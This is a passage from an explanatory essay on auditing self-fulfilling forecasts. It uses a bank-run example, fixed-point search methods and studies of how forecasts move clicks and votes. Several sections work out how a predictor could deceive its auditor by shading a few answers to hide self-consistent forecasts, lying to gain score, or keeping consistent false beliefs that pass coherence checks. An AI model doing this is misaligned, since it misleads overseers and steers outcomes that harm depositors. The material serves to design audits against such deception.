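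An exact touch is a coincidence, but as depositors become calmer or more nervous, fixed points appear and vanish in pairs, and each pair does so at an exact touch. The auditor can look for stretches where the gap comes close to zero and then moves away again, and query them more densely. At any finite precision, the auditor cannot distinguish a touch from a near miss or from two crossings very close together, so the list should record "none, one or two fixed points near 0.77".

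The search can report a fixed point that doesn't exist if f jumps. Suppose a central bank guarantees deposits whenever the published risk is above 0.5, so that a run has a probability of 0.7 after any announcement up to 0.5 and 0.2 after any higher one. The gap changes sign at 0.5, so bisection converges there. But however narrow the interval becomes, the gap stays near +0.2 on one side and −0.3 on the other. The search must therefore also check that the gap has shrunk along with the interval.

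In this example, the fallback that Bengio and colleagues suggest would release 0.5, the answer with the smallest miss, and the probability of the run would then be 0.7. They call the miss the residual and include it among the explicit criteria that auditors may approve. Their design also lets the system withhold its answer, which seems better than releasing a figure known to be 20 points too low. If the system does release the figure, it should show the residual alongside.

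Randomising between 0.5 and a slightly higher forecast can again make the forecasts right on average, though each one is still wrong by 0.2 or 0.3. Perdomo proves that a learning algorithm can find such a mixture from n observed outcomes, even if f jumps, with an average error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proposes using conditional forecasts instead. If a forecast affects the outcome only through something observable, a prediction conditional on that observation does not depend on what the forecaster announces. For example, if the newspaper's report influences the bank only through withdrawals made by noon, it could print the chance of a run for each possible level of those withdrawals. A correct conditional forecast exists even where no correct unconditional one does, but readers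 must still judge how many people will withdraw.

### Several probabilities at once

A forecast over three outcomes, or a pair of forecasts about two connected banks, has at least two dimensions, so two neighbouring queries can no longer bracket a fixed point. The auditor has to solve the system of equations F(p) = f(p) − p = 0, where every component of the gap must be zero at once. Numerical analysts have three main families of methods for finding more than one solution.

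Interval methods work with whole boxes of announcements and can prove that a box contains exactly one solution or none. According to *Certifying zeros of polynomial systems using interval arithmetic* (2020), Krawczyk devised the standard test in 1969 as an interval version of Newton's method, and Moore recognised in 1977 that it could certify solutions. For a box X with a point y inside it, the test computes a second box,

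K(X) = y − Y·F(y) + (I − Y·F′(X))(X − y)

Here F′(X) is a range that contains every slope of F within the box, Y is the inverse of the slope at y, and I is the identity matrix, which is 1 for one variable. *Complete mathematical characterization of two simple toggle-switch biological systems* (2023) applies the test to a biological switch and states that the box holds exactly one solution if K(X) lies inside X, and none if the two don't overlap. If neither is true, one splits the box and repeats the test on each part.

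The bank's single equation shows both results. For the interval from 0.55 to 0.63, with y = 0.59, K runs from about 0.595 to 0.605, which is inside the interval, so the interval contains exactly one fixed point. For the interval from 0.3 to 0.4, with y = 0.35, K runs from 0.85 to 0.95, which is entirely outside the interval, so it contains no fixed point. This is the slope argument that was still missing for the stretches around each fixed point. But the test requires guaranteed bounds on the slopes, and a trained model's answers at separate points don't provide them.

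Deflation finds solutions one at a time by removing those already known. *Deflation techniques for finding distinct solutions of nonlinear partial differential equations* (Farrell, Birkisson and Funke, 2014) extends a method that Brown and Gearhart developed in 1971 for ordinary systems of equations. After finding a solution r, one divides F by the distance to r and runs the same solver again, often from the same starting point. This is repeated for each new solution until the solver fails to converge.

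At the bank, Newton's method started at 0.2 leads to 0.1. Dividing the gap by p − 0.1 leaves −1.5(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9), and the same start now leads to 0.6. Dividing by p − 0.6 leaves −1.5(p − 0.9), which gives 0.9. Dividing by p − 0.9 leaves the constant −1.5, which is never zero, so there are no more solutions.

In less tidy problems, a solver's failure to find another solution does not prove that none remain. *Deflation Techniques for Stellarator Equilibrium and Optimization* (2026), which applies the method to plasma in fusion devices, cites earlier tests in which the number of solutions found depended on the parameters the user chose. A solver can also report a false solution. In an example from Farrell and colleagues, the solver went to about −120 million, where dividing by the squared distance had made the function look like zero. They fix this by adding a constant to the factor that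 multiplies F, and an auditor can also avoid it by keeping the search between 0 and 1. Errors in the predictor's answers are a worse problem, because dividing by a small distance magnifies them. An error of 0.005 in the gap becomes 0.5 at a distance of 0.01 from a known solution.

Continuation methods start from an easier problem and follow its solutions as it is gradually changed into the real one. For the bank, an obvious choice is to vary how often readers pay attention. If they never do, the only fixed point is the run's probability of 0.3 from the earlier example. As the share of occasions on which they pay attention rises to 100%, this point moves smoothly down to 0.1. The other two fixed points appear as a pair when the share reaches about 95%, and no path connects them to the first. *Deflation for semismooth equations* (2019) identifies this as the general weakness of continuation,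 which finds only solutions on a connected branch, whereas deflation can find solutions on other branches.

For polynomial equations there is a version without this weakness, homotopy continuation, which follows paths through the complex numbers. It begins with a system G that is easy to solve and has at least as many solutions as F could have. By Bézout's theorem, which *Numerical Nonlinear Algebra* (2023) uses for this purpose, that number is at most the product of the equations' degrees. The method then follows every solution of

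H(z, t) = (1 − t)F(z) + γtG(z)

as t goes from 1 to 0, where γ is a random complex number. *Bertini for Macaulay2* (2013) describes the resulting guarantee: with a suitable G, the method finds every isolated solution with probability 1. It may also return points that aren't isolated solutions, and *Homotopy Iterators* (2025) gives an example in which one path diverges and another is redundant. *A priori bounds for certified Krawczyk homotopy tracking* (2025) combines path-following with Krawczyk's test, so that each step comes with a proof.

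The bank's equation has degree 3, so the method could start from the three complex solutions of z³ = 1 and end at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. But an auditor who has only a predictor's answers must first fit a polynomial to them, and the guarantee then applies only to the fitted curve. Four exact queries would be enough to recover the bank's curve if the auditor already knew it was a cubic.

### How a small error shortens the list

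All these methods take the predictor's answers as given, but small errors in those answers change the bank's list considerably. Near a fixed point, a small error in f moves the fixed point by roughly that error divided by the difference between 1 and the slope of f. If the predictor understates f by 0.01 everywhere, the fixed points move from 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 to about 0.084, 0.648 and 0.868. The unstable point, 0.6, moves furthest because the slope there is closest to 1.

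Between 0.6 and 0.9 the gap peaks at about 0.022, at p = 0.767. If the predictor understates f by 0.023 everywhere, the gap it calculates is negative throughout that range, and both upper fixed points disappear, leaving only one at about 0.066. The newspaper would print that figure, the run would have a probability of about 0.089, and the auditor would record a steering range of zero instead of 0.8. To remove the two lower fixed points, the predictor would have to overstate f by more than 0.054.

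An honest predictor could easily be off by two or three percentage points when forecasting a bank run. The completeness certificate can allow for errors of a known size. *Regret analysis of the Piyavskii-Shubert algorithm for global Lipschitz optimization* (2020) widens the algorithm's bounds by the largest possible error in each evaluation, which raises the threshold for ruling out fixed points by the same amount. With 100 queries and errors of up to 0.02, the threshold rises from 0.005 to 0.025. The auditor then can't rule out any fixed point between about 0.5 and 0.95. This is much less informative than a list of three numbers, but it doesn't wrongly rule out 0.6 and 0.9.

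A predictor could hide the upper fixed points without shifting the whole curve. In the ten-query search, it could answer seven queries truthfully and understate f at 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85 by at most 0.022. The gap would then change sign only once, between 0.05 and 0.15, and bisection would lead the auditor to 0.1 as the only self-consistent answer.

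## Can the predictor be trusted about announcements it never makes?

If the newspaper only ever prints 0.1, the auditor can use the outcomes to confirm that f(0.1) is 0.1, but not to learn what would have happened if the newspaper had printed 0.65. A predictor that estimates f(0.65) as 0.64 therefore has the same record as one that gives the true value of 0.66, even though the lower estimate can cause the auditor to miss two fixed points.

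### Answers that no outcome tests

Heitzig lists as an open question how to estimate f for reports that nobody makes, since only the actual report gets an outcome to compare it with. A well-behaved deployment layer can make this lack of data worse. If it always releases the same fixed point, every outcome is evidence about f at only that value of p.

Historical data do not solve this problem. Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein point out in the Alignment Forum post *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that such data contain no cases in which the predictor's own forecast affected the outcome. A predictor trained on them could learn to forecast the world as it will be once people have read the forecast. It could also learn to forecast a world without its answer, or one in which some other system publishes forecasts and the predictor does not connect that system with itself. All three fit the training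 data equally well, but only the first gives f.

Developers could hide a small random share of the answers until the events are over, and train only on those. This supplies outcomes for the baseline but none for f(0.65). Even the baseline may be contaminated, because people who don't get an answer tend to ask again in different words. The reply then influences the event whose forecast the developers meant to hide.

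### Evidence that a run was already coming

A predictor can also give a wrong value of f because it estimates a different quantity. Suppose half of all banks are weak and half are sound, and the newspaper can usually tell them apart. It prints 0.9 for 90% of weak banks and 10% of sound ones, and 0.1 for the rest. After a printed 0.9, a weak bank has a run with probability 0.95 and a sound one with probability 0.4. After a printed 0.1, the probabilities are 0.5 for a weak bank and 0.05 for a sound one.

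Seeing a printed 0.9 is therefore evidence that the bank is weak, whereas setting the figure by hand leaves the odds even. With z for the bank's condition, the two calculations are

seeing p: sum over z of P(z | p) × P(run | p, z)

setting p: sum over z of P(z) × P(run | p, z)

The do-operator marks the second calculation. It removes the effect of the bank's condition on the printed figure but keeps the figure's effect on the depositors.

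| Printed figure | Probability of a run if one sees it | Probability of a run if one sets it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.275 |
| 0.9 | 0.895 | 0.675 |

A predictor that treats the announcement as evidence would report both 0.1 and 0.9 as self-consistent to within half a percentage point, although neither is. Every figure that a well-calibrated newspaper prints would look like a fixed point to such a predictor, because the frequency of runs after each figure roughly matches that figure.

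The two calculations agree if the predictor already knows the bank's condition, since the printed figure then adds no information about it. Heitzig notes that they also agree if someone outside hands the predictor a hypothetical report, and that the difference matters only when the predictor models the process that generates its own reports. A capable predictor probably models that process.

For this reason, Bengio and colleagues require the Predictor to learn to correctly answer queries that contain the do-operator. No learning signal may flow back through a released prediction that appears in a simulated chain of events used for training. This removes the reward for steering, as a stop-gradient does. They also require that setting the answer change only the Predictor's beliefs about the future.

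An auditor could test that last condition without observing any outcome. The auditor would ask the predictor how likely it is that the bank's loans had already gone bad last year, first if the newspaper is made to print 0.1 and then if it is made to print 0.9. In the example, the predictor should answer 0.5 both times. A predictor that treats the announcement as evidence would answer 0.1 and 0.9.

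To teach the predictor the difference, Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial cases of performative prediction and adding the results to the training data. One such case could be an example from elsewhere in their paper, where a number moves up or down by one at each step. The announced probability of an upward move determines the real one in such a way that every announcement between 1/4 and 3/4 fulfils itself. Developers can try every announcement in this toy case and record what follows, which they cannot do with real banks. The predictor would still have to generalize from such cases to frightened depositors. The design assumes that past data already constrain the mechanisms that produce the future, and the paper reports no experiment testing whether the predictor can generalize in this way.

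When given all the numbers, current language models mostly distinguish the effect of an imposed choice from the frequency observed when people chose for themselves. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven models tables of battery tests in which technicians chose the charging speed and used slow charging more often on batteries from the better production line. The models had to say how a battery would fare if someone imposed a charging speed on it. Of 70 answers, two were clearly wrong, both on the same table. DeepSeek V4-Pro answered 0.6735 where the truth was 0.605, and GLM 5.3 answered 0.375 where it was 0.275. Both gave the observed frequency instead, although they got every ingredient of the correct calculation right when Potash asked for each one separately. These errors of about 0.07 and 0.10 were rare, but they are three to four times the error of 0.023 that removed two of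 the bank's fixed points.

### A predictor that decides what goes on the list

A written selection rule does not stop a predictor from pursuing a goal if it can misreport f. Suppose the predictor favours runs, and the deployment layer must release the safest self-consistent answer. In the ten-query search, the predictor overstates f at 0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55, by at most about 0.053, and answers truthfully everywhere else. The gap then changes sign only between 0.85 and 0.95, so the search finds only 0.9. The deployment layer follows its rule and releases 0.9, and about 900 banks in a thousand have runs, as forecast.

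Because the choice is now made in readable code, anyone can confirm that the code picked the safest answer on the list. The auditor now needs to know whether the list is complete, which depends on whether the predictor honestly reports what it expects.

A dishonest predictor is also much less likely to be caught hiding a fixed point than inventing one. If it falsely claimed that f(0.3) was 0.3 and the newspaper printed that figure, about 246 banks in a thousand would have runs instead of the predicted 300, and the auditor would notice. If it hides a real fixed point, the newspaper prints another real one, and every outcome agrees with the forecast.

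Bengio and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that deceives in this way. Such a predictor would have to make many false statements that fit together. Predictors like that are rare among those training could reach, and nothing in the training rewards them. But they limit the argument to harms that require many errors or very large ones. At a single bank, five errors of about five percentage points or less are enough to cause harm, so the argument is less reassuring here than against an elaborate plot.

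### What a scored predictor gains by misreporting

A predictor may have an incentive to distort f even if its only objective is a good score. Economists encountered this problem in decision markets, where a decision-maker asks for a forecast of each available action's outcome and then takes the action that looks best. Here the actions are the possible announcements.

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2025) describes an intensive care unit where a certain type of patient dies in 90% of cases without extra care and in 20% of cases with it. The doctors ask a predictor for both probabilities. If it answers honestly, they give the extra care, and its forecast of 0.2 earns an expected quadratic score of 0.68. If it claims that more than 90% would die even with extra care, the doctors withhold that care. Its accurate forecast of 0.9 without extra care is then scored instead, and earns an expected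 0.82. The predictor isn't penalized for the lie, because no patient receives the treatment that would expose it.

The same can happen at the second bank described earlier. If the rule is to release the safer answer, the predictor can raise its score from 0.58 to 0.905 by hiding the fixed point at 0.3.

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike gives a single forecaster a reason to be honest about every action. A rule that gave higher scores for good outcomes could help, but the designer would then have to specify how good each outcome is, and people consult a mere predictor to avoid having to do that.

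Chen and co-authors showed in 2011 that honesty returns if the decision-maker randomises and gives every action some chance. Suppose the chance of taking action a is π(a), which may depend on the forecasts, and one divides the score for that action by π(a). The expected total is then

sum over a of π(a) × score(a)/π(a) = sum over a of score(a)

The less likely a forecast is to be tested, the more the test counts, and the two effects cancel. The predictor can still influence which action is taken, but it no longer gains by doing so, and it does best by making each forecast accurate. In the hospital, a lie about extra care would usually go untested, but a test would count for enough that the predictor should expect to lose by lying.

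Hudson notes that people can rarely commit themselves to taking a terrible action at random, that they may not know the exact probabilities they assign, and that tiny probabilities require huge amounts of data. Suppose the newspaper prints its chosen answer 99% of the time and otherwise picks one of the ten search values at random. Each value then comes up in about one forecast in a thousand. Estimating f(0.65) with a standard error of one percentage point requires about 2,200 outcomes, which means 2.2 million forecasts. Over that many forecasts, the newspaper would also print a 0.95 risk of a run for about 2,200 banks, which would make their actual risk 0.93.

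Hudson proposes scoring two or more predictors against each other, with each receiving its own score minus the average of the others'. Steering towards a predictable outcome raises every predictor's score equally, so none of them gains. In a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, networks trained in the ordinary way, which rewards influencing the choice, first improved and then became much less accurate about the full set of actions. Networks trained on the competitive score kept improving. The proofs assume that every predictor knows the true probabilities, and they give a strict incentive for honesty only about the action taken. For the other actions, they show only that lying brings no gain, although a rival can exploit a large enough lie. The competitive score therefore protects the decision better than it protects a list of fixed points, because the list depends on all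 the announcements that no predictor makes.

These results apply to predictors that respond to their scores. If training passes no signal through the choice of announcement, as Bengio and colleagues require, scoring does not reward the lie, but it also does not correct mistakes about unreleased answers. A predictor with a goal of its own may also accept a lower score to reach that goal.

### Checking the answers against each other

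An auditor can check whether the predictor's answers are consistent with each other even without outcomes. Suppose it predicts that printing a forecast of 0.65 would lead to a run with probability 0.64. The auditor then asks, in separate sessions, how likely queues are to form by noon after that announcement, and how likely a run is with and without queues. If the answers are 0.7, 0.85 and 0.22, the implied probability of a run is 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.22 = 0.66, which contradicts the direct answer of 0.64.

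Similar tests check that rewordings of one question get the same answer, and that a run by Friday is not rated more likely than one by the end of the month. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) assembled ten such rules and measured each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. Across the models tested, scores on a rule about conditional probabilities correlated above 0.9 with accuracy on real questions.

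Potash ran a test very similar to the queue test, prompted by the same Scientist AI design that Bengio and colleagues describe. Each model read a short set of records, such as the track records of several news sources, and gave the probability of an event directly. In separate calls, it judged the hidden factor behind the event, such as whether a source was careful, and gave the probability of the event under each possibility. All seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts. The gap between the direct answer and the probability implied by the separate judgments averaged 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5, the two most coherent models.

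That is impressive, but a lie of two points is enough to hide the bank's upper fixed points, so a single lie would look like ordinary inconsistency. The auditor has a better chance of detecting lies across many banks, because a predictor that always understated the direct answer would produce inconsistencies that mostly pointed the same way. The inconsistencies of these two models pointed in both directions and almost cancelled out.

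Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to distinguish unstable answers from persistent contradictions. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equally large gaps on average. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would shrink them, but Gemini's persisted. For every model, larger gaps came with larger errors against the known truth. An auditor can therefore treat a gap as a warning that an answer is unreliable, though which of the two figures to distrust varied by model.

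Hypothetical-announcement queries have a special weakness, because each contains a number, and a number in the prompt can make a model's forecasts less coherent. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) collected 365,100 answers from 15 models about the chances that a stock's return would fall in various ranges, and computed the largest profit that a trader could guarantee from the contradictions. They ran most of their variations on GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of the 15. The guaranteed profit from betting against it was 0.2% of the amount staked, rising to between 0.7% and 0.8% for questions about a single day two, five or ten years ahead. The profit also rose when the person asking remarked that their phone battery was at 70%, and much more when they said that their gut feeling was about 70%.

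If an irrelevant number disturbs a forecast, the p in a hypothetical announcement may do so as well. Andrews and Sarkar measured the contradictions but not the direction of the pull. If the pull is towards p and moves every answer halfway from f(p) to p, each gap halves. The fixed points stay where they are, but the largest gap between 0.6 and 0.9 falls from 0.022 to 0.011, so an error half as large is enough to erase both of those fixed points. The slope at 0.1 also appears to be 0.70 instead of 0.40. An auditor can test for such a pull by mentioning the same number in a remark that has nothing to do with the bank.

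### A false curve without contradictions

No set of coherence checks can expose a predictor that distorts all its answers consistently. To report 0.64 in the queue example, a predictor can lower the probability of queues from 0.7 to 0.67, which gives 0.67 × 0.85 + 0.33 × 0.22 = 0.64. It then only has to answer every question as if depositors were slightly calmer than they are. Those answers all fit a single picture of the world, so they agree across rewordings and time horizons, and no trader can guarantee a profit from them. Andrews and Sarkar illustrate the general point with a forecaster who is perfectly coherent but certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%.

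Coherence is also easy to impose on forecasts. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of repairing contradictory forecasts from a system built on GPT-5.1, using 1,587 questions.

| Repair | Change in contradictions | Change in forecasting error |
|---|---|---|
| Move the forecasts to the nearest consistent set | −100% | −2.8% |
| Ask a language model to reconcile them, without special training | −100% | +4.0% |
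| Train a model to reconcile them using the forecaster's reasoning | −82% to −90% | −9.3% |

The language model without special training removed every measured contradiction but made the forecasts worse. So if a developer reconciles the answers before the auditor sees them, passing the checks means little. Training on real outcomes doesn't reliably make forecasts coherent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that such training cut a small model's violations of the rule for "A and B" by 75%, but caused a 46% increase in violations of the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1.

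When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions about a stock into one query, the contradictions almost disappeared. A predictor that sees all the questions at once can make its answers agree, whether or not it is honest. Asking the questions in separate sessions makes this harder for a dishonest predictor, because it can't see its other answers. But a predictor that always applies the same false picture of depositors can still answer consistently.

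The remaining check is to compare the predictor's answers with what happened after actual announcements. If the newspaper or a rival once printed 0.65 for similar banks, the auditor can ask the predictor about those banks, with the outcomes withheld, and see whether runs followed as often as it predicted. But unless someone chose the figures at random, the editors had reasons for printing 0.65, so the records mix the effect of printing the figure with the effect of the evidence behind it.

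Simulations avoid that mixture. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) runs a simulated world once unchanged and once with a deliberate change, so forecasts about either version can be checked against an outcome. In a small pilot with Claude Opus 4.5, adding an empty condition to the questions barely affected accuracy, while a real change to the world made the forecasts much worse, so the conditional wording was evidently not the difficulty. One could similarly run a simulated bank once for each figure that might be printed and obtain all of f, including its values for figures a real newspaper would never print, but that f would describe only simulated depositors.

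## How much does the announced answer change what happens?

An auditor who doubts the predictor's account of f can vary what the newspaper prints and count the runs. That is slow and may do harm, so it makes sense to find out first how much an announcement can change the outcome. A forecast of tomorrow's rain has no effect on the rain, so nobody needs to ask why the predictor chose it. If a forecast has only a slight effect, the predictor has little to choose between, and the auditor can usually spend the effort elsewhere. But there are several ways to measure the effect, and it can be slight by one measure but not by another.

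### The slope and the steering range

The slope of f is how much the event's probability changes per unit change in the announcement. In the simpler of two models in Chan (2022), *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, announcing a changes an event's probability from p to αa + (1 − α)p, so the slope is α everywhere. If the slope is below 1 everywhere, there is only one self-consistent answer.

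A steeper slope does not guarantee more than one. Chan's other model covers elections in which a confident forecast keeps the favourite's supporters at home, so that extreme announcements pull the probability towards 0.5. For a favourite who would otherwise win with probability 0.8, it gives

f(a) = 0.8 − 1.2(a − 0.5)²

The slope is 1.2 at a = 0, but there is only one self-consistent answer, about 0.734. The steering range is therefore zero, even though announcements can move the probability anywhere from 0.5 to 0.8.

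The steering range, which is 0.8 for the bank, also doesn't measure how far a predictor can move the outcome through small errors. In the earlier example with a slope of 0.97, an announcement that missed by 0.021 moved the outcome from 0.8 to 0.121. If the absolute value of the slope never exceeds s, and s is below 1, an announcement that misses by t leads to an outcome within st/(1 − s) of the fixed point. This limit is about 32 times the miss when s = 0.97 and equals the miss when s = 0.5. A slope below one half everywhere is therefore a reasonable working threshold for skipping the rest of the audit, because a predictor allowed errors of two percentage points can then move the outcome by at most two points in either direction.

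### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure for competition authorities that want to know how far a digital platform can steer its users. It is

P = the largest value, over the actions a open to the firm, of the average over participants u of E[dist(z(u), z_a(u))]

Here z(u) describes participant u under the firm's current action, z_a(u) describes the same participant if the firm took action a instead, and dist is the distance between the two. In the newspaper example, the participants are banks and z is a bank's probability of a run. If the newspaper now prints 0.1 for every bank, switching to 1 would have the largest effect, raising the probability to 0.946, so the newspaper's performative power is 0.846. If it now prints 0.6, its performative power is only 0.519. Unlike the steering range, performative power depends on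 the current announcement and includes announcements that are not self-consistent.

P is a maximum, so the measured effect of any single alternative is a lower bound on P. Hardt and colleagues also prove that steering can improve a firm's accuracy over ordinary fitting to past data by at most a constant times P. A predictor with almost no power can therefore gain almost no accuracy by steering. It could still steer to serve a hidden goal, since even a tiny shift might be very valuable for that goal.

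Averages can hide such shifts. A forecast that ruins one bank in a thousand and does not affect the others has a power of 0.001. In an example from Hardt and colleagues, the position of a search advertisement made a difference of 0.0048 clicks per impression, which adds up to 4,800 clicks per million impressions.

The result also depends on how many people the forecast reaches. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that when a second traffic service enters the market, each service's forecasts reach fewer drivers and move traffic less. In a simple model of competition, two firms with interchangeable services are enough to reduce performative power to zero. At the bank, the two upper fixed points exist only if depositors pay attention to the newspaper on at least about 95% of occasions. An auditor who measured f when the figure was 90% would find only one fixed point and might not measure again.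 The auditor should therefore repeat the measurement when circulation grows or when other newspapers start to print the predictor's figures.

### The change in the odds of a named harm

The safety design of Bengio and colleagues measures influence on harm instead. The designers name a harmful event H, and the deployment layer compares two of the predictor's probabilities:

increase = logit Q(H | c, do(release q)) − logit Q(H | c, do(withhold))

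The logit of a probability p is its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and c is the context. A decrease in the logit counts as zero. If the increase reaches a fixed threshold, the deployment layer withholds the answer. Suppose H is the run, and its probability is 0.3 if the newspaper prints nothing. Printing 0.9 raises the log-odds by 3.04, which multiplies the odds of a run by 21. Printing 0.6 raises the log-odds by 1.25, and printing 0.1 lowers them, which counts as zero.

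This measure suits rare disasters. A forecast that raises the probability of a war from one in a million to one in ten thousand adds only about 0.0001 to the probability, too little to notice in a steering range, but it adds 4.6 to the log-odds. But Bengio and colleagues clip every probability to between some small ε and 1 − ε to keep the log-odds finite. With ε = 0.001, both probabilities of war become 0.001 and the measured increase is zero. The measure is also less sensitive to changes in the middle of the range. A forecast that raises the probability of a run from 0.45 to 0.55 adds only 0.40 to the log-odds, but causes 100 more runs among a thousand banks.

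The measure compares publishing an answer with publishing nothing, not with publishing a different self-consistent answer. If a bank were so weak that a run had probability 0.95 without any forecast, publishing 0.9 would count as harmless even if 0.1 was also self-consistent. Bengio and colleagues note that the measure assumes withholding a forecast is the cautious option. Readers who are used to a weekly figure might find a missing one more alarming than a number. Limiting the effect of each release also doesn't limit their combined effect. Twenty releases that each add 0.1 to the log-odds of the same harm could together multiply its odds by about seven, so the design sets a separate limit for the whole deployment.

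The main weakness for an audit is that the predictor supplies both probabilities. If it understates how much an announcement affects runs, it understates the harm by the same amount.

### Measuring f without asking the predictor

Editors could print a randomly chosen figure for each of many similar banks. The figure would then not depend on the bank's condition, so the auditor could estimate f(0.65) from the share of banks that had a run after 0.65 was printed. If the editors randomise only whether they print their usual figure, the auditor can check the log-odds measure for that figure but cannot find other fixed points.

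A large effect can be seen with few banks. If ten banks were given 0.1 and ten were given 0.9, about one bank in the first group and nine in the second would have runs. Locating the fixed points takes far more data, because the gaps between f(p) and p are small. The standard error of a frequency over n independent banks is √(f(1 − f)/n). Near p = 0.77, where the upper gap is widest, f is about 0.789 and the gap is 0.022. Reducing the standard error to 0.011, half the gap, requires about 1,350 comparable outcomes for that one announced value. Even then, the measured gap would fall short of two standard errors half the time. Detecting the gap by that standard in four experiments out of five takes about 2,650 outcomes.

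| Printed figure | Gap f(p) − p | Outcomes needed for two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.051 | 240 |
| 0.55 | −0.012 | 7,100 |
| 0.65 | +0.010 | 8,400 |
| 0.767 | +0.022 | 1,350 |
| 0.85 | +0.014 | 2,400 |
| 0.95 | −0.022 | 540 |

To check all ten values in the earlier search this way, the auditor would need about 22,000 outcomes, 70% of them for the two values next to the unstable fixed point. Few kinds of event happen that often under similar conditions.

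Before skipping the rest of the audit, the auditor must show that the effect is small, which also takes many outcomes. Showing that two announcements lead to the same probability to within about two points takes up to 5,000 outcomes for each. Testing two announcements may not be enough. In Chan's election, announcements of 0 and 1 both lead to a probability of 0.5, so an auditor who tested only those two would find no influence.

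These numbers hold only if a figure printed for one bank has no effect on the others, but real panics spread. Suppose the newspaper prints the same figure for every bank in a region, each region has 50 banks, and outcomes within a region have a correlation of 0.05. The auditor then needs about 3.5 times as many banks, or roughly 4,700 instead of 1,350. If one run can bring down the whole banking system, the auditor gets only one outcome from each crisis.

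### What search engines do to clicks

A search engine's ranking is a kind of forecast of what users want, and it also affects what they click. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this effect without help from the search companies. They recruited 85 people to install a browser extension that randomly either left each search page alone or rearranged it in one of several ways. Between September 2023 and January 2024, the extension recorded 56,971 clicks, 45,625 of them usable. Almost all were on Google.

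When the extension swapped the first two results, the share of clicks going to the original first result fell from 43% to 24%. Moving it to third place lowered its share by 27 percentage points. On the 3.2% of occasions when Google showed a shopping box, the researchers estimated that adding advertisements and boxes while moving the first result down one place reduced its clicks by 66%.

In every arrangement, the result in first place got the most clicks. So if we treat a ranking as a forecast of which link will be most popular, several different rankings would each have been about right once users saw them, much as three different forecasts are right for the bank. Relevance also affected clicks, since Google's own first choice got more clicks in first place than other results did when the extension put them there. Google's click records alone would not have been enough to separate this effect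 from the effect of position.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues had to assume that one rearranged search did not change how people behaved on the next. They kept the changes small enough that early users gave no sign of noticing them, made repeated searches show the same arrangement, and discarded each person's first four days of clicks. An earlier experiment on Bing, cited in the European Commission's case against Google, had ended after a week because users were sensitive to the loss of quality. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues approached their own participants personally or by email, so the sample was not representative, but the Commission had reported a similar loss of clicks in Britain when a result dropped two places.

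The total effect of an answer is its average effect on each user multiplied by the number of users it reaches. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner do this calculation for a hypothetical shopping site that gets 80% of its search referrals from Google, 70% of them while it is among the top two results. They take the average effect in those positions to be 0.8 × 0.66, so Google could influence 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or about 30%, of the site's traffic. Likewise, even if the newspaper's figure frightens every reader, it causes few runs if few depositors read it.

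### What election forecasts do to voters and markets

In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) randomised the probabilities announced to players in a voting game. Each of 1,171 people started with $15 and played five rounds on randomly assigned teams. A vote cost $1 and made the team more likely to win, and players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw a projected vote share and a probability of winning. The researchers said these came from a poll of the players but had drawn them at random. A probability 20 points away from even odds lowered voting by 3.4%, and one 40 points away lowered it by 6.9%. Changes in the projected vote share had no detectable effect.

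The difference probably comes from how people interpret the two kinds of number. In a separate survey, respondents who read that a candidate had an 87% chance of winning expected them to get 64.6% of the vote. Those who read the equivalent vote share, 55%, expected 56.5%. An auditor who measures f for one format therefore can't assume the same curve holds for another.

Lower turnout doesn't change who wins if equal shares of both sides stay at home. Westwood and colleagues found no evidence in the game that it mattered whether the forecast favoured the player's own team. They argue that in real elections such forecasts affect the leading candidate more, as in Chan's second model. A small difference between the two sides could then decide a race as close as Michigan in 2016, which Hillary Clinton lost by 0.2%.

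Evidence from real elections is mixed. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories in which turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after exit polls were released. Exit polls nearly reveal the result, so ordinary forecasts presumably have smaller effects. In *One in a Million*, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020) showed voters polls indicating either a close race or a less close one. The polls changed voters' beliefs about the race but not their turnout, and a much larger trial during the 2014 elections for governor also found little relationship between perceived closeness and turnout. Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues caution that the strength of this evidence depends on how far the polls moved beliefs. Biggers, Hendry and Huber (2024) reach the opposite conclusion in *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout*.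 They object that some earlier experiments compared messages about closeness with messages on other themes, so differences in wording could also have affected turnout.

Markets seem to react faster. On the night of the 2018 congressional elections, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House, because its model drew biased conclusions from partial counts. Westwood and colleagues report that the odds on the betting site PredictIt then rose above 50% and that yields on US government bonds briefly rose by 2 to 4 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Such an error helps an auditor because it changes the forecast without changing the facts. But traders could see the same partial counts and may have made the same mistake, so the error isolates the forecast's effect less well than choosing the forecast at random would. People had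 also already cast most of the votes, so the error moved prices but not the election.

### Learning from forecasts that someone has already made

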